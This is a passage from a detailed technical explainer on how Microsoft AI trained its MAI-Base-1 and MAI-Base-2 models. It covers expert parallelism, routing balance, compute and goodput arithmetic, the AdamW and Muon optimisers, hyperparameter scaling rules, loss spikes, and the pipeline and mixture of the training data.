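One solution is to give each chip a slice of every matrix and have it fetch the other slices as needed. In a very sparse network, this means moving an enormous number of expert parameters. The alternative, expert parallelism, leaves the experts in place and sends the tokens to them. Wojdyla reports that expert parallelism let the Marin team train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion, while keeping the number of active parameters about the same.

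Microsoft AI used expert parallelism for MAI-Base-1 in groups of 64 chips, with each chip holding eight of the 512 experts in each expert layer. After the router assigned tokens to experts, every chip sent compressed tokens to the chips holding the assigned experts, which then sent back their results. Engineers call this exchange all-to-all because any chip may need to send data to any other.

The speed of the exchange depends on the network connecting the chips. Microsoft trained both models on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which come in racks of 72 with a fast internal network called NVLink. Nvidia explains that spreading experts over more than eight of the older H200 chips means using a slower network. Microsoft AI kept each group of 64 chips within one rack and held the other eight as spares in case of failures. The 8,192 chips formed 128 groups, each with its own copy of all the experts and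 its own share of the text to train on. At the end of every step, the groups combined their corrections over InfiniBand, the network between racks.

In the main phase, each step covered 134 million tokens, or one sequence of 16,384 tokens per chip. Since every token goes to eight experts, a chip sends up to 131,072 compressed lists of numbers into each expert layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 800 megabytes, and a similar amount comes back. Without compression, the transfers would be more than twice as large. To hide some of the transfer time, the software divides a chip's eight experts into groups and transfers the tokens for one group while another is calculating.

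Limited memory also slowed the training of MAI-Base-1. At first the chips discarded each layer's parameters after use and fetched them again when calculating the corrections, and they spent much of that phase waiting for the network. The engineers then moved some intermediate results from the chips' own memory to that of the ordinary processors beside them, which left enough room to keep the parameters in place and avoid the second fetch.

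### Why uneven routing leaves chips idle

A layer finishes only when its busiest chip does. If one chip in a group of 64 receives 50% more tokens than average, the others have to wait for it, and the group uses at most about two-thirds of its capacity. Without a balancing mechanism, a router can produce much larger imbalances, because the experts it selects most often early in training learn faster, which leads the router to select them even more often.

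The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss during training. In a common form, it is

B = a · N · Σ fᵢ pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of all assignments that go to expert i, pᵢ the average weight that the router gives it, and a a small constant. If every expert gets an equal share, B equals a. If the router put everything on one expert, B would be N times larger.

Microsoft AI uses a penalty of this kind and calculates the shares over all the tokens in a step. Balancing each chip's sequence separately would mean spreading a single Python program evenly over all 512 experts, which would discourage any of them from specialising in code. In Microsoft's experiments, counting over the whole step mattered much more than the type of balancing. A method without a penalty did about as well, as long as it also counted over the whole step.

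This improves learning but doesn't guarantee an even load on the hardware. Experts can be balanced over 134 million tokens even when the 64 sequences in one rack happen to include a lot of code and overload a few chips. The other racks then have to wait, because all the racks combine their corrections before the next step.

The load on the experts was most uneven at the start of training. In an untrained network, attention averages all earlier tokens almost equally, so different tokens come out similar and the router sends them to the same experts. In one layer that Microsoft AI examined, the busiest expert received almost four times the average load. When the engineers made attention contribute nothing at first and let its influence grow during training, the busiest expert's load fell to about 1.6 times the average, and the model learned more efficiently.

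In the second version of the design, Microsoft gave each expert a fixed number of token slots, twice the average number of tokens per expert. Fixed sizes are easy to program, but the chips spend time processing empty slots, and when an expert's slots are full, any other tokens sent to it continue without its contribution. From the third version on, Microsoft let every token reach all its chosen experts, partly because the limit could change the results of comparing balancing methods, even if few tokens exceeded it.

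The Marin team initially accepted the loss of some assignments of tokens to experts. Wojdyla reports that, with fixed places, the software dropped 3.4% of them and achieved 21.5% utilisation on the same type of rack. Dial's chart of the finished run shows that the team later switched to exchanges of variable size.

Accepting every token means that a chip can suddenly receive too many, run out of memory and crash the run. In MAI-Base-1, an overloaded chip therefore processes its tokens in several rounds of limited size. It also discards certain intermediate results and recalculates them when it needs them for the corrections. These steps keep memory use within a known limit but add some work.

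### How experts in every layer became affordable

For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft improved memory handling and the distribution of work among the experts to reduce the time lost to imbalance. According to Le Monde Informatique, utilisation of the expert layers rose from 24% to 35%, which allowed the company to put experts in every layer.

The ladder results for the earlier design suggest why. Models with experts in every layer, even with a shared expert, took about 22% more training time to reach the same loss. Raising utilisation from 24% to 35% cuts the time an expert layer needs for the same arithmetic by about 31%. If expert layers had accounted for 60% of the training time in the slower design, this would shorten training as a whole by about 19%, just enough to cancel the disadvantage. The 60% is an assumption, and the ladder models were much smaller than MAI-Base-2. Faster expert layers would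 also help the alternating layout, but less, since it has half as many.

IT之家 gives an average utilisation of 21% for the whole run, well below the 35% of the expert layers. Attention, the exchange of corrections between racks and the extra communication that the Muon optimiser requires also take time. MAI-Base-1 had reached about 20%, so overall utilisation barely changed. Holding it steady was still an achievement, because Microsoft was now using twice as many chips and a layout that had previously been slower.

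### The arithmetic of the two runs

Taking 50 trillion as the number of training tokens, the rule of six FLOPs per active parameter per token gives

6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

for MAI-Base-2. By the same rule, the main phase of MAI-Base-1 comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴, so the new run used nearly four times as much compute. Both figures leave out attention's comparisons between tokens.

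Running 16,000 chips (GPUs) for 38 days takes 14.6 million GPU-hours. Dividing the total FLOPs by that time gives an average of about 460 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU.

| | MAI-Base-1, main phase | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 chips | 8,192 | 16,000 |
| Duration | about 21 days | 38 days |
| GPU-hours | 4.2 million | 14.6 million |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
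| Average speed per chip | 420 trillion FLOPs per second | 460 trillion FLOPs per second |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 17% | 18% |

The duration for MAI-Base-1 is inferred from the time the run lost. Microsoft AI reports that the run lost 51 hours, which left it with a goodput of 90%. Goodput is the time a run would have taken if nothing had gone wrong, divided by the time it actually took. If 51 hours was a tenth of the total, the run lasted about 510 hours.

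The last row uses a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOPs per second, which is Nvidia's official figure for 16-bit numbers on this chip and the one Microsoft AI uses to calculate utilisation. For MAI-Base-2, the token count and the length of the run give 18.3%. Separately reported figures give a very close result, since IT之家 reports a goodput of 89%, and 89% of 21% is 18.7%.

This agreement also settles a discrepancy in the reported number of chips, which is 16,000 in Le Monde Informatique but 6,000 in the AI-written summary attached to IT之家's article. With 6,000 chips, each would have had to average 49% of its peak for 38 days, more than twice the utilisation given in the same summary, so the 6,000 is almost certainly a typing error.

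Utilisation percentages depend on the peak used to calculate them, so comparing companies' figures means little unless they use the same peak. MAI-Base-1 used 8-bit numbers for about two-thirds of its main matrix arithmetic, and the chips can process these twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If MAI-Base-2 used the same mixture, each chip's peak would be about 3,750 trillion FLOPs per second, and the average of 460 trillion would be only 12% of that. NVIDIA advertises 1.4 exaFLOPs per second for a rack, or almost 20,000 trillion per chip, but that figure is for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zeros that the chip can skip.

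The chips were idle for less than the four-fifths of the time that the low utilisation might imply. Microsoft AI's figure leaves out operations limited by memory speed, and it counts a calculation only once even if the chips repeat it to save memory. Utilisation is also lower because Microsoft AI chose to give up some speed to ensure that two runs with the same settings and hardware produce identical models, down to the last bit. Adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so the software fixes the order everywhere and switches off a feature of the NVLink network that would otherwise speed up the sums.

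### Failures and restarts

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 on Microsoft's own infrastructure at a single site in the Phoenix area of Arizona. When thousands of chips work in step, one faulty part can stop all of them. Microsoft AI lists crashed nodes (the computers that hold the chips), unreliable network links, exhausted memory and stalled saves among the problems it tracked.

The largest part of the 51 lost hours, 18 hours, came from the run going slower than normal because of saves, network trouble, memory shortages or hardware going in and out of service. For another 14 hours, the run made no progress at all. A further 6.5 hours went to repeating work, since a restarted run has to go back to its last saved state, called a checkpoint, and redo every step after it.

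A checkpoint contains the parameters, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat after a failure, but each save can hold up training. Microsoft AI's software copies the state into the memory of the ordinary processors, and training continues while a separate program writes it to storage. Spare processes are kept ready to replace failed ones, so the run can restart without setting everything up again. Because training is reproducible, the steps repeated after a restart should give exactly the same losses as before, and a difference means something is wrong with the hardware or the software.

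Microsoft AI also tries to keep bad hardware out of the run. Every new or repaired node must pass long tests of its chips, memory and links. Further tests then cover the connections within the rack and, in selected cases, between racks. A rack needs at least 16 healthy nodes, with four chips each, to host a group of 64 chips. Several racks had fewer, and Microsoft excluded them from large runs.

MAI-Base-2's goodput was 89% over 38 days, so Microsoft lost about 100 hours of training. Across 16,000 chips, that is 1.6 million GPU-hours, nearly four times the loss on MAI-Base-1 and more than a third of the GPU-hours used in the earlier model's whole main phase. Goodput hardly changed between the two models, even though the number of chips doubled. If each chip fails as often as before, doubling the number of chips doubles the interruptions per day, and each interruption stops twice as much hardware.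 Keeping goodput level therefore requires more reliable equipment or recoveries that take about half as long.

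## The optimiser, its settings and the stability of training

After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, or slope of the loss, for every parameter. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The simplest optimiser multiplies each gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. This works badly for language models because gradients differ greatly in size across the network, so a rate that suits one parameter is far too high or too low for another.

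Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 with AdamW, for years the standard optimiser. For MAI-Base-2 it switched to Muon to make training more stable and efficient, according to Le Monde Informatique.

### AdamW scales each weight separately

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight w, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m/(√v + ε) + λw)

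Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. AdamW also corrects both averages in the first few steps, when they are based on few gradients. Dividing by √v removes the gradient's scale, so a weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves as far as one whose gradient is always 10. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

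For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI set β₁ to 0.95 and β₂ to 0.925, so the optimiser's two running averages mostly reflect the last 20 and 13 steps, respectively. The main phase had about 224,000 steps of 134 million tokens each.

### Muon treats a matrix as a whole

Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. AdamW ignores this and would treat the same weights identically if they were in any other order. Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, makes use of the matrix structure. Its update has three steps:

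M ← μM + G

M = UΣVᵀ, O = UVᵀ

W ← W − η(sO + λW)

G is the gradient for the weight matrix W, and M is the momentum, a decaying sum of recent gradients. The middle line is the singular value decomposition of M. The columns of V are directions in the input, the columns of U are the matching directions in the output, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of each pair. Muon sets every strength to 1 by dropping Σ. The factor s adjusts the update for the shape of the matrix.

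For example, a 2×2 momentum matrix with 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has strengths of 3 and 0.1. U and V are both the identity matrix, so O is too. A plain gradient step would move the weights 30 times as far in the strong direction as in the weak one, whereas Muon moves them equally far in both.

AdamW's first step would give the same result here, because it divides each entry by its own size. The two optimisers differ when the directions don't line up with individual entries. Rotating the same matrix by 45 degrees gives 1.55 on the diagonal and 1.45 off it, while the strengths remain 3 and 0.1. Muon still produces the identity, but AdamW's first step turns all four entries into 1, which gives a strength of 2 in the strong direction and zero in the weak one.

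This helps if weak directions contain things the model rarely gets to learn. They may also contain noise, which Muon amplifies equally. *Musec* (2026) studies an alternative called spectral clipping, which lowers strengths above a threshold and leaves weak directions unchanged. With a threshold of 1, the strengths in the example would become 1 and 0.1. The experiments used small networks and at most about 8 billion tokens each, so they offer little guidance for a run of 50 trillion tokens.

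Calculating U and V exactly is slow on a GPU. Muon approximates UVᵀ with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The program divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, calls the result X, and then usually repeats this five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each round leaves the directions alone and applies the same polynomial to every strength. In the example, the strengths change as follows:

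| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.13 |

The values never settle at exactly 1. Jordan chose coefficients that raise small values quickly, and in practice a result between roughly 0.7 and 1.2 is good enough.

Muon stores one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two. At four bytes per average, this saves about 11 terabytes of memory for 2.8 trillion parameters. Engineers generally keep AdamW for parameters that don't act as ordinary matrices, such as the table of token representations.

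### Whole matrices on thousands of chips

AdamW's updates are easy to divide among chips, because a chip can update a weight using only that weight, its gradient and its two running averages. Microsoft AI therefore divided MAI-Base-1's parameters and running averages among the chips, and each chip updated its own share. With Muon, every entry of UVᵀ depends on every entry of M, so a chip that holds only part of M can't compute its part of UVᵀ alone. For example, suppose a matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and two chips hold one row each. Each chip alone can only scale its row to length 1, which gives the nearly identical rows (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.0995). The correct rows, computed from the whole matrix, are (0.74, −0.67) and (0.67, 0.74).

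MAI-Base-1's dimensions show roughly how much communication and arithmetic Muon would have added there. Each chip worked with about 14.7 billion expert parameters, and 128 chips in different groups worked with the same ones. If every chip collected its expert matrices whole before each update, it would receive about 29 gigabytes per step at two bytes per number, on top of the usual traffic. All 128 chips would then repeat the same Newton–Schulz arithmetic. For the first matrix of one expert, five rounds take about 2.2 × 10¹² FLOPs, while training that matrix on its average of 2.1 million tokens per step takes about 4.0 × 10¹⁴. Orthogonalising the matrix once would therefore add 0.6% to the arithmetic, and repeating it on all 128 chips would add 72%.

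Assigning each matrix to a single chip is much more efficient. The eight experts that a chip holds in each of 39 layers contain 624 matrices in total, so each of the 128 chips could take about five. Each chip would receive the summed gradients for its matrices, orthogonalise them and send out the new weights. This moves about as much data as AdamW does, though the work is harder to share evenly because the matrices differ in size.

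Microsoft made several adaptations to limit the overhead of exchanges between GPUs, according to Le Monde Informatique. Assigning owners is one option, and researchers have published others, such as MuonBP. In MuonBP, each GPU usually orthogonalises only its own block of a matrix, and the GPUs periodically combine their blocks to orthogonalise the whole matrix.

Microsoft Research's *Dion* describes a method that orthogonalises only a low-rank approximation of the momentum, meaning a limited number of its directions. Dion keeps the rest in the momentum matrix, so anything the approximation repeatedly misses builds up until it enters a later update. On a model with 120 million parameters, Dion's update took longer than Muon's and brought no significant gain, but at larger scales Dion began to outperform Muon. Dion came from Microsoft, but that doesn't mean MAI-Base-2 used it. A team that assigns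 owners well can keep the full Muon update, so it has less need for an approximation.

### How much Muon gains at scale

In September 2025, Wen, Hall and colleagues published *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which compared ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Earlier work had claimed that newer optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but had often tuned them more carefully than AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately and compared results only at the end of training, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls. Muon and other methods that work on whole matrices were the fastest, but their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

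If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate, it would be about 1% at MAI-Base-2's 80 billion active parameters, hardly enough to justify the extra communication.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion three months later, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the size of the model by fixed rules, and Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage vanished quickly as the models grew. So some of the decline in the earlier study may have come from its settings, although neither study tested models close to the size of MAI-Base-2.

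Microsoft's choice of Muon is evidence from a much larger scale, because a gain that was fading towards 1% along the scaling ladder should have counted against it. But MAI-Base-2 also had a new layout and new data, so its overall improvement over MAI-Base-1 doesn't show how much Muon contributed. Measuring that would require a second run of similar size with AdamW, which nobody is likely to pay for. Microsoft also wanted Muon for its stability, which might have justified the change even with a small gain in efficiency.

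Later evidence from small models has the same extrapolation problem. *Puro-2B* (2026), about a low-cost model trained on consumer graphics cards, estimates the compute saved by a Muon variant called MuonH from five models with 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate assumes that the saving stays the same multiple of compute in larger training runs, which is the point in dispute. The range around the estimate was calculated by leaving out one model at a time, so it reflects how much individual models affect the result but not the uncertainty about which curve to fit.

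Pre-training loss may also be the wrong basis for choosing an optimiser. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the gap between Muon and AdamW in fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a narrower task, changes sign as the amount of pre-training data grows. So the optimiser that gives the lower pre-training loss could still produce a worse finished model.

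### Settings that change with scale

The optimiser's settings, such as the learning rate, are called hyperparameters because engineers choose them and training doesn't adjust them. Badly chosen settings can make a good design look worse than a poor one. The best values change with the size of the model and the length of the run, so Microsoft couldn't copy them from a small rung of the scaling ladder to the final run of MAI-Base-2. Instead, it used the ladder to fit rules that predict the best values.

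If the learning rate is too high, updates overshoot and the loss may diverge, while a rate that is too low leaves the weights short of where they need to be at the end of the run. Microsoft's rule for MAI-Base-2 calculates the rate from the number of tokens per parameter and the number of steps. Both matter because a longer run needs less movement per step to cover the same distance, and noise from individual batches has more steps in which to accumulate.

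For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI raised the learning rate steadily over the first 12 billion tokens, or about 90 steps, to a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁴, then lowered it along a cosine curve to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Developers more often finish at a hundredth of the peak. Microsoft AI chose a tenth because it found that this gave better results after reinforcement learning, rather than for its effect on the base model's loss.

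**Batch size.** The batch is the text that the model processes before each update. Microsoft scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so four times the batch calls for twice the rate. A standard argument supports this. Averaging the gradient over four times as many tokens halves its random noise. AdamW and Muon both normalise the size of the update, so when noise dominates the gradient, halving the noise doubles the share of each update that goes in a useful direction. Doubling the rate as well makes each step four times as productive, which makes up for taking a quarter as many steps on the same text. The total random drift also stays the same, because random movements add up with the square root of the number of steps, so a quarter of the steps would halve the drift and twice the rate doubles it again.

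The argument fails once the batch is so large that noise no longer dominates. A larger batch then makes the gradient only slightly more accurate, and doubling the learning rate mainly adds a risk of overshooting. This matters for a large run because keeping thousands of chips in use requires large batches.

At every step, weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient, so old updates gradually fade. MAI-Base-1 used a coefficient of 0.1 for most weights. At the peak learning rate, this shrank them by 0.002% per step, and an update faded to about 37% of its original size after 50,000 steps, or 22% of the run. Microsoft used a coefficient of only 0.01 for attention weights and 0.005 for the table of token representations, because these parameters benefited less from decay.

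A run on a small rung may have far fewer than 50,000 steps. With the same rate and decay, its early updates would hardly fade, and the small run would be a poor model of the large one. The decay therefore has to change with scale, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) also recommends. One approach is to keep the fading time at a constant share of the run. With four times the batch and a quarter of the steps, ηλ must then be four times as large. The square-root rule doubles η, so λ must double too. Microsoft also fitted a rule for weight decay.

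With Muon, weight decay also limits how strongly a matrix can amplify its input. Each update has a strength of about s in every direction, and the decay removes a fixed fraction of the matrix at each step, so in the long run the matrix's strength in any direction cannot grow much beyond s/λ. AdamW limits individual weights in a similar way, but thousands of moderate weights can still combine to amplify one direction very strongly. This is one reason to expect steadier training with Muon.

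Dropout switches off random outputs during training, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any one of them or to overfit. All the outputs are active when people use the finished model. Many large language models train without dropout, but Microsoft AI used a rate of 0.15 in every layer of MAI-Base-1 after finding on the scaling ladder that dropout improved results when used alongside weight decay.

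Microsoft set the dropout rate for MAI-Base-2 using a rule that depends only on the number of active parameters. The risk of memorisation also depends on how often the training text is repeated, but the small rungs used to fit the rule repeated their data as often as the final run, so the rule did not need to include repetition. Microsoft would have to check the rule again if it repeated its data much more often in a later model.

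### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Often the loss soon returns to its previous course. If it doesn't, engineers usually go back to a checkpoint from before the spike and skip the text that preceded it, or lower the learning rate.

MAI-Base-1's loss spiked several times early in training. It recovered quickly each time without Microsoft AI skipping any text or changing any settings. The spikes mainly affected code and tended to occur when a few experts received far too many tokens. The cause is unclear. The router may have sent code to experts that handled it badly, or a stretch of unusual code may have caused both the imbalance and the high loss.

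Several features of MAI-Base-1 already protected it against extreme values. The network rescaled queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. Each query and key contained 128 numbers, so an attention score could not exceed about 11.3 unless the network learned to enlarge them again. The software calculated the most sensitive quantities, including attention and router scores, with 32-bit numbers. Microsoft also limited the norm of the gradient, its overall size across all parameters, to 1. If the norm was 5, the program divided every gradient by 5.

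For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft reports two further measures, clipping of activation gradients and "score centering".

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network calculates for each token. The program works backwards from the loss and finds the gradients of the activations first. For a weight matrix, it then combines them into

G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ

where xₜ is the list of numbers that token t feeds into the matrix, δₜ is the gradient of the matrix's output for that token, and the sum runs over all tokens in the batch. The limit on the norm applies to G, after the tokens have been added together. Clipping activation gradients limits δₜ, before they are.

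In an invented example, a thousand tokens each contribute a gradient of size 1 in one direction, and one abnormal token contributes 9,000 in another. Scaling the total gradient down to a norm of 1 leaves 0.11 for the thousand tokens and 0.99 for the abnormal one, which still determines the direction in which the weights move. Limiting each token's gradient to 10 instead makes the thousand tokens outweigh the abnormal one by 100 to 1. The difference between the two methods is greater with Muon, because orthogonalisation discards the overall size of the momentum anyway. Limiting the norm of G therefore only restricts how much one bad batch counts relative to the other batches in the momentum.

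Clipping could also protect 8-bit arithmetic from extreme gradients. MAI-Base-1's software set the scale for its 8-bit numbers from the largest values in the previous 1,024 steps, so one extreme gradient could distort the scale for the next 1,024 steps.

The better-known method of adaptive gradient clipping acts on the gradient of the weights, like the limit on the norm, but the size it permits depends on the size of the weights. Clipping δₜ does not require a comparison with the size of the weights, and Microsoft's term gives no reason to assume one.

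The meaning of "score centering" is less clear, because the network calculates scores in both attention and the router, and centring could mean subtracting either of two averages. One possibility is the average over all the options for a single token, such as the router's 512 experts. Subtracting this average doesn't change the weights in exact arithmetic, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 1,001 and 1,000 give the same weights as 1 and 0, about 73% and 27%. In the usual 16-bit format, however, 1,001 rounds to 1,000 and both weights become 50%. Subtracting the average before rounding avoids this error.

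Muon could make this kind of drift more likely. Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the true gradient in that direction is zero and the computed gradient contains only rounding errors. Five rounds of Newton–Schulz can enlarge a very weak direction almost 500 times. If Muon also updates the matrix that produces the scores, these errors could slowly push all the scores up or down.

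The other possibility is to subtract each expert's average score over many tokens. This would change the routing, because an expert that scored highly on everything would lose that advantage, and the router would choose it only for tokens on which it scored higher than usual. This would directly address the imbalance that accompanied MAI-Base-1's spikes, whereas subtracting the average over experts would leave the choice of experts unchanged, apart from rounding.

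## The training data

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-2 on roughly 50 trillion tokens, about 40 trillion of text and 10 trillion of multimodal data, which includes images. Microsoft counts 20 trillion unique text tokens and 4.5 trillion unique multimodal tokens, so on average the model trained on the text twice and on the multimodal data about 2.2 times.

Microsoft's announcement also led to reports that image-related data made up 18% of the total, but 10 trillion out of 50 trillion tokens is 20%. Rounding could explain the gap of about a trillion tokens, since 9 trillion out of 50 trillion is 18%. The 18% could also be a share of the unique tokens, since 4.5 trillion out of 24.5 trillion is 18.4%. Rounding seems more likely because developers usually describe a mixture by the tokens the model trained on.

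### From web page to training text

The June report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes how Microsoft AI prepared the text for MAI-Base-1. The company used no ready-made open datasets and did all the processing itself, starting from web pages, PDFs from the web, books and journals, and public code from GitHub.

Microsoft's crawler, a program that follows links and copies web pages, has collected about 1.2 trillion pages. It copies only what a site's owner permits in a file that tells automated programs what they may collect. Another program extracts the main text from each page's code and identifies the language. Filters then remove adult content, pirate sites and anything else that breaks company policy.

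Removing exact copies is easy. The software computes a short fingerprint of each page's text and keeps one page per fingerprint. Near-copies are harder, because comparing every pair among 423 billion pages would take almost 10²³ comparisons. Microsoft AI uses a method called MinHash, which treats a page as a set of short word sequences and measures the similarity of pages A and B as

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

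A hash function gives every sequence a random-looking number, and the software keeps the lowest number on each page. Two pages have the same lowest number with probability J. The software repeats this with many hash functions, sorts the results into b groups of r numbers, and treats two pages as possible duplicates only if they agree on an entire group. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

For example, with 20 groups of 13 numbers, the method would catch 99.7% of pairs with a similarity of 0.9 but only 3% of pairs with a similarity of 0.6. Microsoft AI set its threshold at 0.8.

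| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| After crawling and text extraction | 1.2 trillion |
| After policy and domain filters | 794 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 423 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 190 billion |
| English pages among these | 73 billion |
| General English pages after quality filters | 4.6 billion |

In the last step, a small model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Classifiers use the list to score the page on qualities such as factual reliability, writing and educational value. Microsoft AI discards the bottom 70% of English pages, and simple rules about word counts and punctuation remove most of the rest.

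Those rules would probably reject the physics tutorial, since equations look like garbled prose. Scientific pages therefore follow a separate route. Seven classifiers detect particular subjects, and two more rate educational value and level. Because ordinary text extraction often damages formulas, the software then returns to the page's original code and splits the page into sections. A language model marks each section "keep" or "remove". This route produced 680 billion tokens of English scientific text, of which only 76 billion were mathematics.

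Copies of public benchmarks, often with answers, are common on the web, especially on GitHub. Microsoft AI noticed that adding code to the training data sometimes improved scores on obscure trivia, and it attributes this to these copies. It excludes Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and searches all its sources for long passages that overlap with benchmarks. It also removes the GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) that the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified uses as problems. Some leaked questions still get through, so the company relies on private tests.

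Finally, Microsoft AI removes duplicates across datasets. It ranks the datasets and keeps a repeated document only in the highest-ranked one that contains it. This complicates experiments on the value of a dataset, because improving one can remove documents from another.

### Choosing the mixture

Microsoft AI then has to decide how much of each source to use. For MAI-Base-1, it grouped its datasets into about ten categories and alternated between two searches. One varied the proportions within a category, such as the balance of code files and code changes, and the other varied the proportions of the categories themselves. Neither search could repeat a dataset more than eight times.

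| Source | Unique tokens | Training tokens | Share of training | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 4.7% | 0.53 |
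| Other web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Most of the code consists of commits, which are saved changes to programs. Microsoft AI collected about 4.5 trillion tokens of commits and 1.3 trillion tokens of complete files. For each commit, the model receives the old version of the files as context and learns to predict only the edit. This resembles a coding assistant's work more closely than writing a file from scratch does.

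The report gives an overall average of 1.03 epochs for MAI-Base-1, but this includes text that wasn't used in training, such as most of the multilingual collection. MAI-Base-1 trained on at most about 17 trillion unique tokens, so the average was at least 1.8 epochs. If Microsoft's figure of 20 trillion for MAI-Base-2 also counts only text used in training, the new model's average of two epochs was at most a small increase.

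### What another pass is worth

Training twice on 20 trillion tokens costs as much compute as training once on 40 trillion, but the second pass teaches the model less than new text would. For several years the standard estimate came from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

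D′ = U · [1 + 15.4 · (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15.4))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs and D′ is the equivalent number of new tokens. With two epochs, D′ is 1.97 times U, so MAI-Base-2's 40 trillion text tokens would be worth about 39.4 trillion new ones. The fourth pass would be worth 85% of a pass over new text, the eighth 66% and the fortieth 8%. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) calls the resulting rule of thumb, that returns diminish beyond roughly four epochs, a "widely cited practical limit".

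Later research gives reasons to be both more and less optimistic about repeating data. The formula uses the same constant, 15.4, for a dataset of any size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) challenges this with a mathematical analysis of a simple model and experiments on a language model. In both, a larger dataset could go through more epochs before training on new data became clearly better. However, in the formula, repetition never does harm, because D′ keeps rising towards 16.4 times U. The scaling law of Vegesna and colleagues adds a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. MAI-Base-2's enormous dataset helps, but its enormous number of parameters may make overfitting worse. Training for two epochs should still lose little compared with using the same amount of new data.

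The benefit of repeating data also depends on the kind of text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* notes that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft Research, gained from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text, written by a language model. The paper suggests that the case for a single epoch mainly concerns huge web collections and may not apply to carefully selected text. Repetition can also help after pre-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, when teaching a model to reason at length, several passes over a small set of examples can work better than one pass over a larger set, even with the same number of updates.

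An average of two epochs also hides the sources that Microsoft repeats most, which tend to be small. If *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* is right that size matters, these sources also tolerate repetition least. For example, if MAI-Base-2 had used the same 300 billion tokens of mathematics, at the same share of its text, each token would have appeared about seven times, just under the earlier limit of eight. A larger model trained for longer would soon need new mathematics or a smaller share of it.

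Before mid-training, Microsoft AI also checks for excessive repetition by comparing two checkpoints of MAI-Base-1 on held-out text from each source. It measures how much of the improvement came from tokens that the model predicted with a probability above 99%. If most of it did, the model is probably memorising or exploiting repetitive text, and Microsoft AI sets a stricter limit on the source in mid-training. The measure is only a proxy, because a source full of standard legal wording or program templates could fail the test even if the model had memorised none of its documents.

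### Newer text

Microsoft gives March 2026 as MAI-Base-2's knowledge cut-off. MAI-Base-1's cut-off varied by source: June 2025 for code, September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for PDFs, and March 2026 for books and journals. If the new date applies to every source, MAI-Base-2 gained nine months of code and six months of web pages. The date may instead describe only the newest source, in which case it is no later than MAI-Base-1's. The first reading is more plausible because MAI-Base-2 is meant to cover current software.

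MAI-Base-2's text total is a third larger than MAI-Base-1's 30 trillion tokens. Microsoft could test the mixture better this time, because its small trial models repeated data as often as the final run would. The other large change was adding images.

### Images from the start

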